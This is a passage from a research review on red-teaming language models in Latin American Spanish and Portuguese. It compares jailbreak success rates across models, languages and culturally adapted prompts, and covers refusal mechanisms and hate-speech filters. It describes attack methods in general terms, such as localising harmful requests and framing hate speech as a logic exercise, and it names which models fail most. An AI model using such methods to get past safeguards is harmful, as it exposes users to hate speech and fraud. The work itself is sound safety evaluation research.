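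Twelve native speakers, three per country, then scored the national versions for natural language, accurate institutions and realism. The average was 1.92 out of 2, but reviewers still found problems that a careful adaptation can miss. Two Chileans preferred *sacar* to the stiffer *obtener* ("to obtain"). One of them marked down a prompt about ChileAtiende, the government services portal, because it wrongly described how people log in. The same reviewer confirmed that an election scenario matched a real rumour, spread with doctored images, that people who disappeared under the dictatorship were eligible to vote. Americans also know rumours about dead voters, but a translated prompt would not mention the national trauma that the Chilean rumour exploits.

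Whether the ASR rises with localisation is unknown, because the files contain only the prompts and these ratings. Even with model answers, the test would be small. Chile's national version has 52 prompts, so a rise of 9.3 points, the Asian average, would mean about five more failures. If five prompts succeeded only in the Chilean version and none succeeded only in the translated one, a split that one-sided would still arise by chance one time in sixteen. Pooling the four countries would help, but less than adding the same number of independent prompts, because all four versions share the same eleven scenarios.

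The test also cannot find harms that have no English counterpart, because all its scenarios began in English, whatever their level of localisation.

### The comparison from Asia

Choi, Lim and Kim (2026), in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, compared translated prompts with culturally adapted ones in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. For each language, they made two versions of 500 harmful English requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated one version directly. They made the other with a method from Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE*, which keeps the intent of a request and replaces its cultural details with local ones. For example, a request for an article insulting a group in New York becomes, in Japanese, a request for one insulting people from Kansai, the region around Osaka. Local experts collected the news stories,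 laws and online discussions that supplied the details, and reviewed the finished prompts.

Choi, Lim and Kim sent both versions to four small open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, LG and Google, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table shows the average over the four models.

| Language | ASR, translated | ASR, adapted | Difference | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | +9.1 points | +2.8 to +14.8 |
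| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | +7.9 points | +5.2 to +11.0 |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | +11.8 points | +9.1 to +18.2 |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | +8.5 points | +2.6 to +18.6 |

The rate rose in all 16 combinations of language and model, although these results are not independent because all four models received the same prompts in each language. An earlier Korean test in *CAGE* also exposed more weaknesses than direct translation did.

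The translated test was most misleading about Google's Gemma 3. Gemma had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the four models in every language on translated prompts, but its ASR rose the most on adapted prompts, by about 15 points on average. In Korean and Thai, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had the lowest ASR on adapted prompts, so a developer choosing between the two models for those languages based on translated scores would have picked the one that did worse on local threats.

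The effect of adaptation varied by language and kind of harm. Choi, Lim and Kim divided the prompts into 12 kinds of harm, and the adapted version had the higher rate in 44 of the 48 combinations of harm and language. For illegal activities, however, adaptation raised the rate by 21.3 points in Korean but lowered it by 1.5 in Japanese and 9.2 in Khmer. For false information, it raised the rate by 20.3 points in Thai and lowered it by 15.5 in Korean. If the kinds of harm are of similar size, each has only about 42 prompts per language, so some of this variation may be chance. Either way, the figures give little basis for predicting the effect on, say, fraud prompts in Peru.

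It is also unclear that missing local knowledge caused the rise. Adaptation can change how serious a request looks. Racism against Black Americans is among the most familiar harms in English training data, while an insult about loud people from Osaka may seem milder, even to a person. A model that complies with the Osaka request might have enough information about the region but classify the insult as harmless. Adapted prompts may also be more specific than translated ones, and specific requests can be easier to answer. To separate these explanations, researchers could have local people rate the severity of both versions and compare only pairs with matching ratings.

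The 9.3-point figure may not carry over to Latin America. The models had 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones. A larger model may know more about local threats and refuse them more often, or it may understand local requests better and give more useful help. Spanish and Portuguese also have far more training text than Khmer. But Japanese has plenty of text too, and its rate still rose by 7.9 points, so plentiful text does not guarantee that translated tests are enough.

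The effect of a prompt's setting can also depend on its language. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) examines this for national-security risks in English and Korean. A similar test for Mexico would include prompts about both Mexican and American threats, each in English and Spanish.

### Local threats in Spain

For *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for harms in each country instead of adapting English ones, which avoids one limit of adapted tests. They used a language model with web search to generate possible local harms, and two native speakers per country helped select from them. The Korean list, for example, includes fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a very large deposit instead of monthly rent.

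The benchmark has 5,500 test cases from ten country-language pairs, none in Latin America. Spanish is paired with Spain, and Portuguese is not included. The benchmark does not systematically cover regional dialects, and its team names a comparison of Spain, Mexico and Argentina as future work. *Anecdoctoring* (2025), which tests disinformation by language and place, also leaves out Latin America, as its Spanish cases concern the United States.

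For each country, *XL-SafetyBench* has 450 harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks and 100 everyday requests that each contain a hidden cultural mistake, such as a gift that locals associate with death. It uses the harmful requests to measure the attack success rate (ASR) and the everyday ones to measure the cultural sensitivity rate, which is the share of relevant answers in which the model points out the mistake. The table compares Spain with the United States.

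| Model | ASR, Spain | ASR, United States | Cultural sensitivity, Spain | Cultural sensitivity, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.3% | 0.4% | 71.0% | 87.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 4.0% | 73.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 19.6% | 7.1% | 57.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.8% | 30.4% | 73.0% | 90.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 48.2% | 3.1% | 21.0% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.2% | 40.4% | 57.0% | 85.0% |
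| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.8% | 29.1% | 56.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 62.4% | 37.3% | 44.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.4% | 94.0% | 7.3% | 25.0% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.9% | 99.3% | 13.0% | 32.0% |

Nine of the ten models had a higher attack success rate (ASR) on the prompts for Spain than on those for the United States, and the average was 48.3% compared with 34.5%. In the translated tests, by contrast, Spanish was often no worse than English. The higher rate in Spain would be consistent with models lacking local knowledge, but the two countries had different prompts, and the Spanish ones may simply have been better attacks. The absolute rates are high by design because the team kept only jailbreaks that had already worked on other models. The team also counted partial or indirect guidance as a success. The two Claude models stayed below 5% in both countries.

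The cultural results suggest that local failures might happen because models often fail to use local knowledge they have. When asked directly about a sensitive custom, the ten models recognised it 83.2% of the time on average across all countries, but they recognised it only 49.9% of the time when it was a detail in a longer request. A test that asks directly about Mexican criminal slang could therefore make a model look safer than it is, because in real misuse the slang would be one word in a request about something else.

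#### Refusing and failing to understand

A model can also have a low ASR because it misunderstands the prompts, as when the school chatbot mistook a *caguama* for a sea turtle. *XL-SafetyBench* separates such answers from real refusals. If an answer gives no help with the harmful request, the judge checks whether it is relevant. A relevant answer that declines the request counts as a proper refusal, while an irrelevant or incoherent one counts towards the neutral-safe rate.

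If a model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% and a neutral-safe rate of 60%, only 30% of its answers are proper refusals. It looks safe because it usually fails to follow the request, and its ASR could rise once its language skills improve.

The large international models almost never gave neutral-safe answers. These answers were more common among 27 models that developers had built or adapted for particular countries, three of them for Spain. Seven of the 27 had an attack success rate (ASR) below 35%, but four of those seven gave more irrelevant answers than proper refusals.

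The judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with human reviewers on 82.9% of a sample of jailbreak answers from seven countries, including Spain, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The same check would help interpret LatAm-RT. If a model's ASR was lower on the national version than on the translated one, the model might have recognised the local threat, or it might have failed to understand the question.

### Hate speech in Portuguese

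The largest Portuguese test with its own source material is MiJaBench, which researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil introduced in *Safety Is Not Universal*. It contains 43,961 jailbreak prompts, 17,980 of them in Portuguese, that ask for hate speech against 16 minority groups. The team took English examples of hate speech from ToxiGen and Portuguese ones from ToxSyn, about 2,000 per group in each language, and used Alibaba's Qwen3 to turn each example into a jailbreak prompt.

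This avoids the "watermelon" problem, but the prompts are still not fully locally written. ToxSyn is a synthetic dataset, and a Chinese model wrote the final prompts. The human reviewers, two of them native Portuguese speakers, checked 864 Portuguese prompts and found harmful intent in all but one, but they did not check whether a Brazilian would write that way.

The team tested 14 models and reported a defence rate, which is 100% minus the attack success rate (ASR). Within a single model, this rate varied by as much as 42 percentage points depending only on the group under attack. For the seven groups that appear in both languages, the table shows how far each group's defence rate was above or below the average for that language.

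| Group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.3 points | +4.9 points |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.5 points | +3.1 points |
| Muslims | +4.9 points | +2.1 points |
| Jewish people | +1.2 points | +4.4 points |
| Indigenous peoples | −2.1 points | −1.1 points |
| Women | −3.4 points | +0.5 points |
| Disabled people | −8.1 points | −4.1 points |

Models protected Black people best and disabled people worst in both languages, but the gap was about 20 points in English and 9 in Portuguese. The researchers suggest that models learned from English data which groups feature most in American public debate, and that these distinctions are weaker in Portuguese. Another possible explanation is that the English and Portuguese examples came from different datasets, so the attacks on a given group may have differed in severity. "Indigenous peoples" also refers to those of the United States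 in the English examples and those of Brazil in the Portuguese ones.

A model that fails to resist nearly every attack will show little difference between groups, so a smaller difference doesn't necessarily mean better protection. In the English results, for example, the smallest Qwen3 model had a defence rate of about 2% and almost no difference between groups. The 32-billion-parameter version had a rate of 16% overall, but 31% for Black people and only 7% to 8% for people with mental or physical disabilities.

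The model judges were slightly less reliable in Portuguese. Three bilingual experts labelled 2,112 answers, and the majority vote of three model judges matched their labels 91.3% of the time in English and 89.6% in Portuguese. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, fell from 0.81 to 0.73. For one of the judges alone, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, it fell from 0.78 to 0.62. Random errors make groups look more alike, but a drop of under two points in accuracy is far too small to halve the differences between them. It does give a reason to ignore very small deviations, such as the half-point for women in Portuguese.

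MiJaBench also leaves out some local targets. Its Portuguese half adds immigrants and elderly people, but not *nordestinos*, people from Brazil's poorer north-east, who often face prejudice in the wealthier south. Another Brazilian test, from Bunn, Sá and colleagues' *Evaluating the Robustness of Small Language Models in Portuguese under Red Teaming*, uses 480 adversarial prompts in Brazilian Portuguese, but it studies how changes in wording affect three small models, not the effect of local content.

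#### Can a model learn to protect a group it has not seen?

The Goiás researchers also tried to fix the uneven protection. They retrained a one-billion-parameter Llama model using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair it is shown. The worse answer in each pair was Llama's own harmful response, and the better one was a refusal by Gemini.

In one experiment, the model was trained without any prompts about Native Americans and then tested on those prompts. Its defence rate rose from 0.32 to 0.73. In a second experiment, the training left out the most effective type of jailbreak, which presents hate speech as an exercise in logic, and the defence rate against it rose from 0.06 to 0.39. If these results hold up, developers would not need training examples for every minority in every country, which would help groups that appear in no dataset.

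However, the researchers acknowledge that the test had no harmless prompts. It therefore cannot show how much of the rise is better judgement and how much is over-refusal, such as turning away a teacher preparing a lesson on Indigenous land rights. The Native American test also used about 2,000 prompts, the number for one language, so it probably covers only English and may not show how well the repair works in Portuguese.

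### Regional stereotypes

Latin American researchers have done more to build local tests of bias than of misuse. Robles, Bernal and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 4,000 prompts for *SESGO*, using Latin American sayings and stereotypes about gender, race, class and national origin. They adapted the method of BBQ, an English bias test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them. A question might describe a rich man and a poor man leaving a shop and ask which one stole something. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the poor man shows bias. The score depends on both how often a model is wrong and which group its errors fall on.

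In *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, by Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2026), 83 participants from community partnerships contributed and checked 4,789 stereotype associations covering 15 Latin American countries. Adding new stereotypes and validating existing ones in the same process produced more unique entries than earlier methods.

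Bias differs from misuse because a model can fail without anyone attacking it. The person asking about the two men in the shop may have no bad intention and still get a stereotype for an answer. The model should give that person a fair answer rather than refuse. A model's score on SESGO also doesn't show whether it will write hate speech on request. Neither dataset can therefore provide an ASR for Latin America.

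Bias and misuse sometimes overlap. de Melo and Souza (2026) measured how respectfully GPT-4o, the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 and smaller versions of both describe people of different genders, races and Brazilian regions, with and without a jailbreak. They found systematic differences between social groups. Bias datasets also record which stereotypes people in a country recognise, and a model needs that knowledge to identify a local insult as hateful.

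In LACES, Ivetta and colleagues found that bias-reduction methods developed elsewhere were less effective on Latin American stereotypes than on the usual benchmarks. Safety training might also work less well on local threats, but showing that would require matched prompts and model answers, which LatAm-RT still lacks.

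## Why might a safeguard weaken when the language changes?

There are five main explanations for why a model might refuse a request in one language but comply with it in another. Each leads to a different expectation for Spanish and Portuguese.

| Explanation | What to expect in Spanish and Portuguese |
|---|---|
| Developers did the safety training mostly in English | More harmful answers than in English, until developers add Spanish and Portuguese examples |
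| The model understands the request but does not recognise it as harmful | Fluent, useful answers to harmful requests |
| The model does not understand the request, so it only appears safe | Few harmful answers but many irrelevant ones, mainly from weak models |
| The language is distant from English | A smaller gap than in more distant languages |
| The safety training is weak in every language | About as many harmful answers as in English |

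Several of these explanations can be true of the same model.

### Does English safety training carry over?

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) ran the most direct test in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They retrained two versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusal behaviour other developers had removed, using direct preference optimisation with refusals as the preferred answers. One run used 2,889 English examples, and another used 2,889 examples in each of 12 European languages, including Spanish and Portuguese. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on 1,400 test prompts per language.

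| Model and language | Refusals removed | Retrained in English only | Retrained in 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, English | 74.7% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama 8B, Spanish | 73.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 8B, Portuguese | 70.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Llama 8B, Slovenian | 58.2% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama 70B, English | 81.1% | under 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 70B, Spanish | 76.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 70B, Portuguese | 74.2% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
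| Llama 70B, Slovenian | 73.3% | 19.8% | 1.5% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not enough to make a model safe in other languages. This holds for Slovenian in the larger model, but in Spanish and Portuguese the English examples accounted for nearly all of the safety improvement. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) similarly reports that safety data from high-resource languages did not carry over reliably to languages with less data.

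The test probably makes the transfer look easier than it is. Meta had already given these models safety training, and removing the refusals may not have erased everything they had learned about harm in Spanish. The English examples may have reactivated that learning instead of teaching something new. The test prompts also came from the same generator as the training prompts, so the result may not hold for unfamiliar attacks. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, refused plain requests about equally well in English and Spanish but was easier to jailbreak in Spanish.

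### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers. Researchers can average these lists over many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and take the difference between the two averages. This difference defines a direction in the model's internal space, and a prompt's position along it serves as a score. The model tends to refuse prompts with high scores.

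Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, studied this direction in 14 languages, including Spanish but not Portuguese. It was nearly the same in every language where the models refused reliably, and interfering with the English direction changed refusals in the other languages too. This shared mechanism could explain why English examples worked so well in Spanish. On 572 translated harmful prompts, the three main models complied about as rarely in Spanish as in English:

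| Model | Complied, English | Complied, Spanish | Complied, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 2.4% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 8.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 2.6% | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues argue that the remaining failures occur because models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. Their measurements only partly support this. In Llama 3.1, the separation score was lower in German (0.22) than in Yoruba (0.32), yet the model complied with only 3.5% of the harmful prompts in German.

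Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, measured how well three small open-weight models separated harmful from harmless prompts in 18 languages. Separation stayed high in the best-resourced languages, including Spanish. It was worst in Guaraní, an official language of Paraguay, where the models barely separated the two kinds of prompt. A safeguard may therefore protect much less when a Paraguayan user switches from Spanish to Guaraní.

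A model can also detect harm and still fail to refuse. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested three models in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, including Spanish, and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Even where refusals failed, the harm score usually still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. But harmful prompts scored lower than they did in high-resource languages, so many fell short of the level at which the model refuses.

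If this is the cause, recalibration should help. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language to adjust the threshold and strengthen the signal in prompts above it. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports a related failure in Sarvam-30B, an Indian multilingual model. The model represented harm almost identically in English and Indian languages but lost the refusal later, while generating its answer.

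The shared mechanism does not extend to every language. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that Qwen2.5 14B represented refusal in Belarusian much as it did in English, but not in Bashkir or Tajik. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and about 90% in each of the other two. Spanish and Portuguese have far more training text than Belarusian, Bashkir or Tajik, so models are unlikely to fail often at recognising plainly harmful requests in either. For Portuguese this is an inference, because none of these studies of internal representations tested that language.

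A shift in scores could also explain why Llama 3.3 refused more requests in Spanish than in English, both harmful and harmless, while Apertus 70B refused fewer of both. Spanish prompts may score higher on average than English prompts in Llama 3.3 and lower in Apertus 70B. Measuring the scores inside the two models would show whether they do.

### Separating the causes statistically

An attack success rate (ASR) combines all these causes in one number. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, separate them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the AI models are the pupils, the harmful prompts are the questions, and a safe response is a correct answer:

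P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The other symbols are:

- θ, the model's general safety in any language
- δ, how much safer or less safe that model is in the language of the prompt
- β, how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
- γ, how much harder the language makes every prompt, for every model
- τ, the extra difficulty of one particular prompt in one particular language
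- α, how sharply the prompt distinguishes safer models from less safe ones

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. Suppose α is 1, θ is 2 and β is 1. The chance of a safe response in English is then σ(1), or 73%. If the chance in Italian is 50%, δ, γ and τ have together lowered the value inside σ from 1 to 0. Identifying which term is responsible requires results from many models and prompts. If this model does worse on most Italian prompts and others do not, the cause is δ. If all models do worse on all Italian prompts, it is γ, and if they do worse only on this prompt, it is τ.

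Zhang and colleagues applied this to the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages. They tested 16 commercial models from five developers at up to four randomness settings each, for a total of 61 configurations. They ran every prompt ten times in each configuration, producing about 1.9 million responses. MultiJail does not include Spanish or Portuguese, and its closest language is Italian. They repeated the analysis on another test set, XSafety, but reported no separate figure for Spanish or Portuguese. Their results therefore bear on the explanations in general but do not measure a gap in Latin America.

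#### General safety and the English reversal

The models' general safety mattered a great deal. When the researchers hid all the results for one language, the method could still predict them from general safety and prompt difficulty. Given one safe and one unsafe response from that language, it ranked them correctly 87.5% of the time. Models that refused requests involving one kind of harm also tended to refuse the others.

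On MultiJail, English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, the opposite of what one would expect from English-centred training. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali prompts. English was also the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations on XSafety, so the pattern is probably not specific to MultiJail. Zhang and colleagues do not know what causes it.

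Failure to understand the other languages seems to explain little of Grok's results. A model judge found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of Grok's responses in English and three low-resource languages, and excluding these responses changed the rates by less than one percentage point. If incomprehension explains so little in Javanese, it is unlikely to explain why a leading commercial model looks safe in Spanish.

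#### Particular prompts

The largest prompt-specific gaps were mostly in physical or practical harms, such as theft, weapons and fraud, and less in discrimination. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts outside a reference set were harder to handle safely than in English, compared with 17% to 27% in seven other languages, including Italian. A model could therefore be about as safe on average in Spanish as in English and still have a serious gap on a few kinds of fraud.

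Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in these gaps, but poor translations produced some of the most extreme ones. One Bengali translation turned a question about stealing a car into one about warming it up. Native speakers examined 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, which fits the concern about local context.

These prompt-level estimates are less reliable than the general ones. To put all languages on one scale, the method treats 40 prompts as nearly equal in difficulty in every language. It also needs a reference language. When the researchers replaced English with other languages, the lists of the 100 largest gaps changed considerably, while the ranking of models by general safety changed much less.

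### Does distance between languages matter?

Safety training might carry over less well to a language whose grammar and vocabulary are very different. Silva and Westphall, in *Além da Distância Linguística* (2026), tested this idea on eight models that developers had specialised in Portuguese, Italian, Swedish or Bulgarian. They fixed three hypotheses in advance:

- The attack success rate (ASR) rises as the language of the prompt gets further from the model's own language.
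- The ASR is lower in languages where the model is more specialised, as estimated from a reading test.
- In an analysis that includes both factors, distance is the stronger and more stable predictor.

For each of the four languages, they chose a "weak" model, which was older or had less documented safety training, and a "strong" one. They used about 310 harmful requests, each a single message, in English and in machine translation, covering 13 languages in total. They translated the responses back into English, and an automated grader scored each from 0 to 1 for useful harmful content. They counted any score above 0 as a success, which is a low threshold.

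| Model | Own language | ASR, own language | ASR, English | ASR, Portuguese | ASR, Spanish | ASR, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagui-7B (weak) | Portuguese | 92% | 98% | 92% | 85% | 9% |
| Sabiá-3 (strong) | Portuguese | 5% | 1% | 5% | 4% | 36% |
| LLaMAntino-2 (weak) | Italian | 67% | 65% | 67% | 65% | 3% |
| LLaMAntino-3-ANITA (strong) | Italian | 8% | 1% | 9% | 8% | 41% |
| GPT-SW3 (weak) | Swedish | 59% | 73% | 35% | 35% | 3% |
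| AI Sweden Llama 3 (strong) | Swedish | 73% | 72% | 20% | 30% | 9% |
| BgGPT-7B (weak) | Bulgarian | 90% | 94% | 84% | 87% | 13% |
| BgGPT-Gemma-2 (strong) | Bulgarian | 9% | 11% | 11% | 10% | 18% |

None of the three hypotheses held. In five of the eight models, the attack success rate tended to fall as distance increased. In the main analysis, an increase of one standard deviation in specialisation was associated with roughly triple the odds of a harmful answer. Silva and Westphall caution that this does not mean competence makes a model unsafe.

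The distance measure may partly explain the negative result. It places Bulgarian slightly closer to Portuguese (0.38) than Spanish is (0.39), and Norwegian further from Portuguese than Arabic or Swahili. That ranking is a poor guide to which languages a Portuguese model can handle. Distance from English does no better at predicting ASR. By the same measure, Portuguese is closer to English than Spanish is, but Llama 3.1 8B, the study's English-aligned reference model, had an ASR of 3% in English, 6% in Spanish and 10% in Portuguese.

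The Swahili results suggest why competence and harmful answers went together. Sagui's ASR was 92% in Portuguese but only 9% in Swahili, probably because it could not understand or write Swahili well enough to help. Sabiá-3's ASR rose from 5% to 36%, which is consistent with a model that understands Swahili but refuses less reliably in it. An unfamiliar language can thus make a badly protected model look safer, even though it can weaken the refusals of a well-protected one. The exact figures are uncertain because the Swahili translations were among the less reliable ones.

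#### What the Brazilian pair can show

Sagui and Sabiá-3 both specialise in Portuguese, yet attack success rates in that language were 92.0% for Sagui and 5.4% for Sabiá-3, a difference too large for the language alone to explain. Sagui's protection is weak in every language it handles well, and it did even worse in English than in Portuguese, so its failures are not a language gap.

Safety training may not explain Sabiá-3's better result, because the two models differ in many other ways. Sagui is an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Sabiá-3 is a commercial model of undisclosed size that users can reach only through the servers of its developer, the Brazilian company Maritaca AI. Their base models and training data also differ. The researchers recorded no blocked requests, but they could not rule out hidden moderation on Maritaca's side. If there was any, the 5.4% partly reflects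 the effect of a filter.

The other pairs have similar problems. In the Swedish pair, the "strong" model did worse in its own language, at 72.6% against 59.4%. Isolating the effect of safety training would require testing the same model before and after it, with everything else unchanged.

### Safety training in regional models

Latam-GPT, an open model that Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinates with partners across the region, would be a good candidate for such a test. A search of research preprints found no paper on the model, but the search did not cover news reports or the project's documentation, which may describe its safety training.

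*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes the safety training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing trained from scratch for Brazilian Portuguese. Learning from Portuguese text did not make the model refuse harmful requests in Portuguese. The team tried direct preference optimisation three times, and the model still complied each time. In one attempt, the training measure reached a perfect score although the model's answers had not changed.

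Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, worked when it used a dedicated set of safety examples. The team mixed in general instructions so that the model would not refuse too much, and tested mixes with 10% to 60% general instructions. Over-refusal did not rise or fall steadily as that share grew, but changed direction at 40% to 50%.

On 218 harmful prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the final model's safety rate started at 94.1%, above the upper limits for the four other Portuguese models tested. However, the five models also differ in size and training data, which weakens this comparison as it does the one between Sagui and Sabiá-3. The team's repeated attempts on its own model are better evidence that the safety training explains the difference.

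Direct preference optimisation has worked on other models. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) found that it cut the attack success rate (ASR) by more than half on three test sets for AMALIA, a model for European Portuguese. It also made a small Llama model more resistant to hate-speech jailbreaks in the experiments at Goiás. The failures with Manacá may therefore come from the model's small size or the choice of training pairs, and developers elsewhere in the region need not rule the method out.

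Menezes and colleagues also found an error in their own earlier reports. On two of the six safety questions in a Portuguese test set, the model judge refused to score any answer. The software dropped those questions without warning, so the published safety scores were based on the other four.

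## How well do automated filters read Latin American Spanish and Portuguese?

A filter can fail in a language even when the chatbot behind it reliably refuses harmful requests, because the two are trained on separate data. The best evidence comes from a test on real tweets, where every publicly available tool did badly. All did somewhat better in Spanish than in English, but most did worse in Portuguese. The platforms' own error rates by language cover only the European Union, and the evidence for Quechua is mainly users' accounts of their own posts.

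### How a score becomes a decision

A classifier splits a post or prompt into words and fragments of words and turns each into a list of numbers. A neural network interprets these lists in context and combines them into a score between 0 and 1. During training, people supply examples labelled harmful or harmless, and software adjusts the network until harmful examples score near 1 and harmless ones near 0. An expression that is rare in those examples, or appears only in an innocent sense, will do little to raise the score. For example, a post that uses *cabecita negra* as an insult might score no higher than one about the bird of that name.

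The company then chooses a threshold above which it removes the post or sends it to a moderator. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 (1%) are harmful and 9,900 are harmless. The table shows invented results for the same filter at two thresholds, and for no filter.

| | Low threshold | High threshold | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts caught | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| Harmful posts missed | 10 | 50 | 100 |
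| Harmless posts flagged | 495 | 50 | 0 |
| Recall (share of harmful posts caught) | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Precision (share of flagged posts that are harmful) | 15% | 50% | – |
| Accuracy (share of all posts handled correctly) | 95% | 99% | 99% |

At the low threshold, the filter catches most harmful posts, but five out of six posts it flags are harmless. Raising the threshold avoids flagging most innocent users, but the filter then misses half the harmful posts. Accuracy is nearly useless here, since a platform with no filter would also be 99% accurate.

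A filter can miss more harm in Spanish than in English for two reasons. If it gives all Spanish posts slightly lower harm scores than their English equivalents, a single threshold will miss more harm in Spanish, and a lower threshold for Spanish would fix that. But if only the harmful Spanish posts get lower scores, their scores will overlap more with those of harmless posts. Lowering the threshold would then catch more harm only by removing more harmless posts, so the filter would need better Spanish training data.

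### Guard models for chatbots

Developers of guard models usually state which languages the models support. Llama Guard 3, the Meta model that graded the answers in M-ALERT, officially covers eight languages, including Spanish and Portuguese. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages and dialects. A list of languages gives no error rates, and Llama Guard 3's list does not distinguish Mexican from European Spanish, or Brazilian from European Portuguese.

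The tutoring chatbot's filters let through far more attacks in Brazilian Portuguese than in English. But they protected a single educational product, so the result may not apply to the large developers' guard models. The result also does not cover how many harmless messages the filters blocked.

A fair test of a guard model would use harmful and harmless messages written by native speakers, and report how often the model misses the harmful ones and flags the harmless ones at the threshold the product uses. For Latin America, it is much easier to find out which languages a guard model supports than how often it is wrong in them.

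### A day of real tweets

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is a more realistic test of social media classifiers. It uses 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages, drawn at random from the roughly 375 million tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022. Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful if it attacked someone for belonging to a group, offensive if it contained insults or swearing without such an attack, and neutral otherwise. All three annotators for Spanish were Mexican. For Portuguese, two were Brazilian and the third was a Mexican who had learned the language.

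The random sample matters because many older test sets come from keyword searches, which make hate look far more common than it is. *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) describes a Portuguese collection, gathered by searching for particular profiles, keywords and hashtags, in which 31.5% of tweets were hateful. In the random samples, less than 2% of tweets in every language were hateful. The low-threshold filter in the example above has a precision of 15% when 1% of posts are harmful, but its precision would be 89% if 31.5% were harmful and nothing else changed.

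Tonneau and colleagues measured performance by average precision, which does not depend on a threshold. They ranked all tweets by the filter's score, from highest to lowest. At each hateful tweet, they calculated the share of tweets up to and including that one that were hateful, and then averaged those shares. If there were three hateful tweets, in positions 1, 4 and 10, the shares would be 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision would be 60%. A perfect ranking gets 100%, and a random one gets roughly the share of hate in the sample, which here is below 2%.

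| Tool | English | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 10.1% | 34.1% | 14.5% |
| Best open-source classifier for the language | 9.0% | 11.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| Aya 23 8B | 3.5% | 7.6% | 2.2% |

Perspective is a widely used Google service that scores comments for toxicity. Llama and Aya are general language models, and the researchers asked them whether each tweet was hateful.

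All four tools did better in Spanish than in English. In Portuguese, Perspective did slightly better than in English and the other three did worse. The Spanish advantage is less certain than it looks, because only about 0.4% of the English tweets (some 80) were hateful, and a few dozen different ones could have changed the English result noticeably. The scores are clearly low, however. On HateCheck, a set of short test sentences written to cover known difficulties, Perspective scored about 95% in all three languages. On existing academic datasets it scored 58.9% in English, 50.9% in Spanish and 30.9% in Portuguese, so anyone relying on those datasets would have expected it to do best in English.

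The tools date from August 2024 and the two language models were small, so larger and newer models may well do better. Platforms also have private classifiers and information that outsiders lack, such as a user's history and the rest of the conversation. The results therefore apply most directly to smaller platforms, newspapers and researchers that depend on public tools.

#### Wrongly flagged posts

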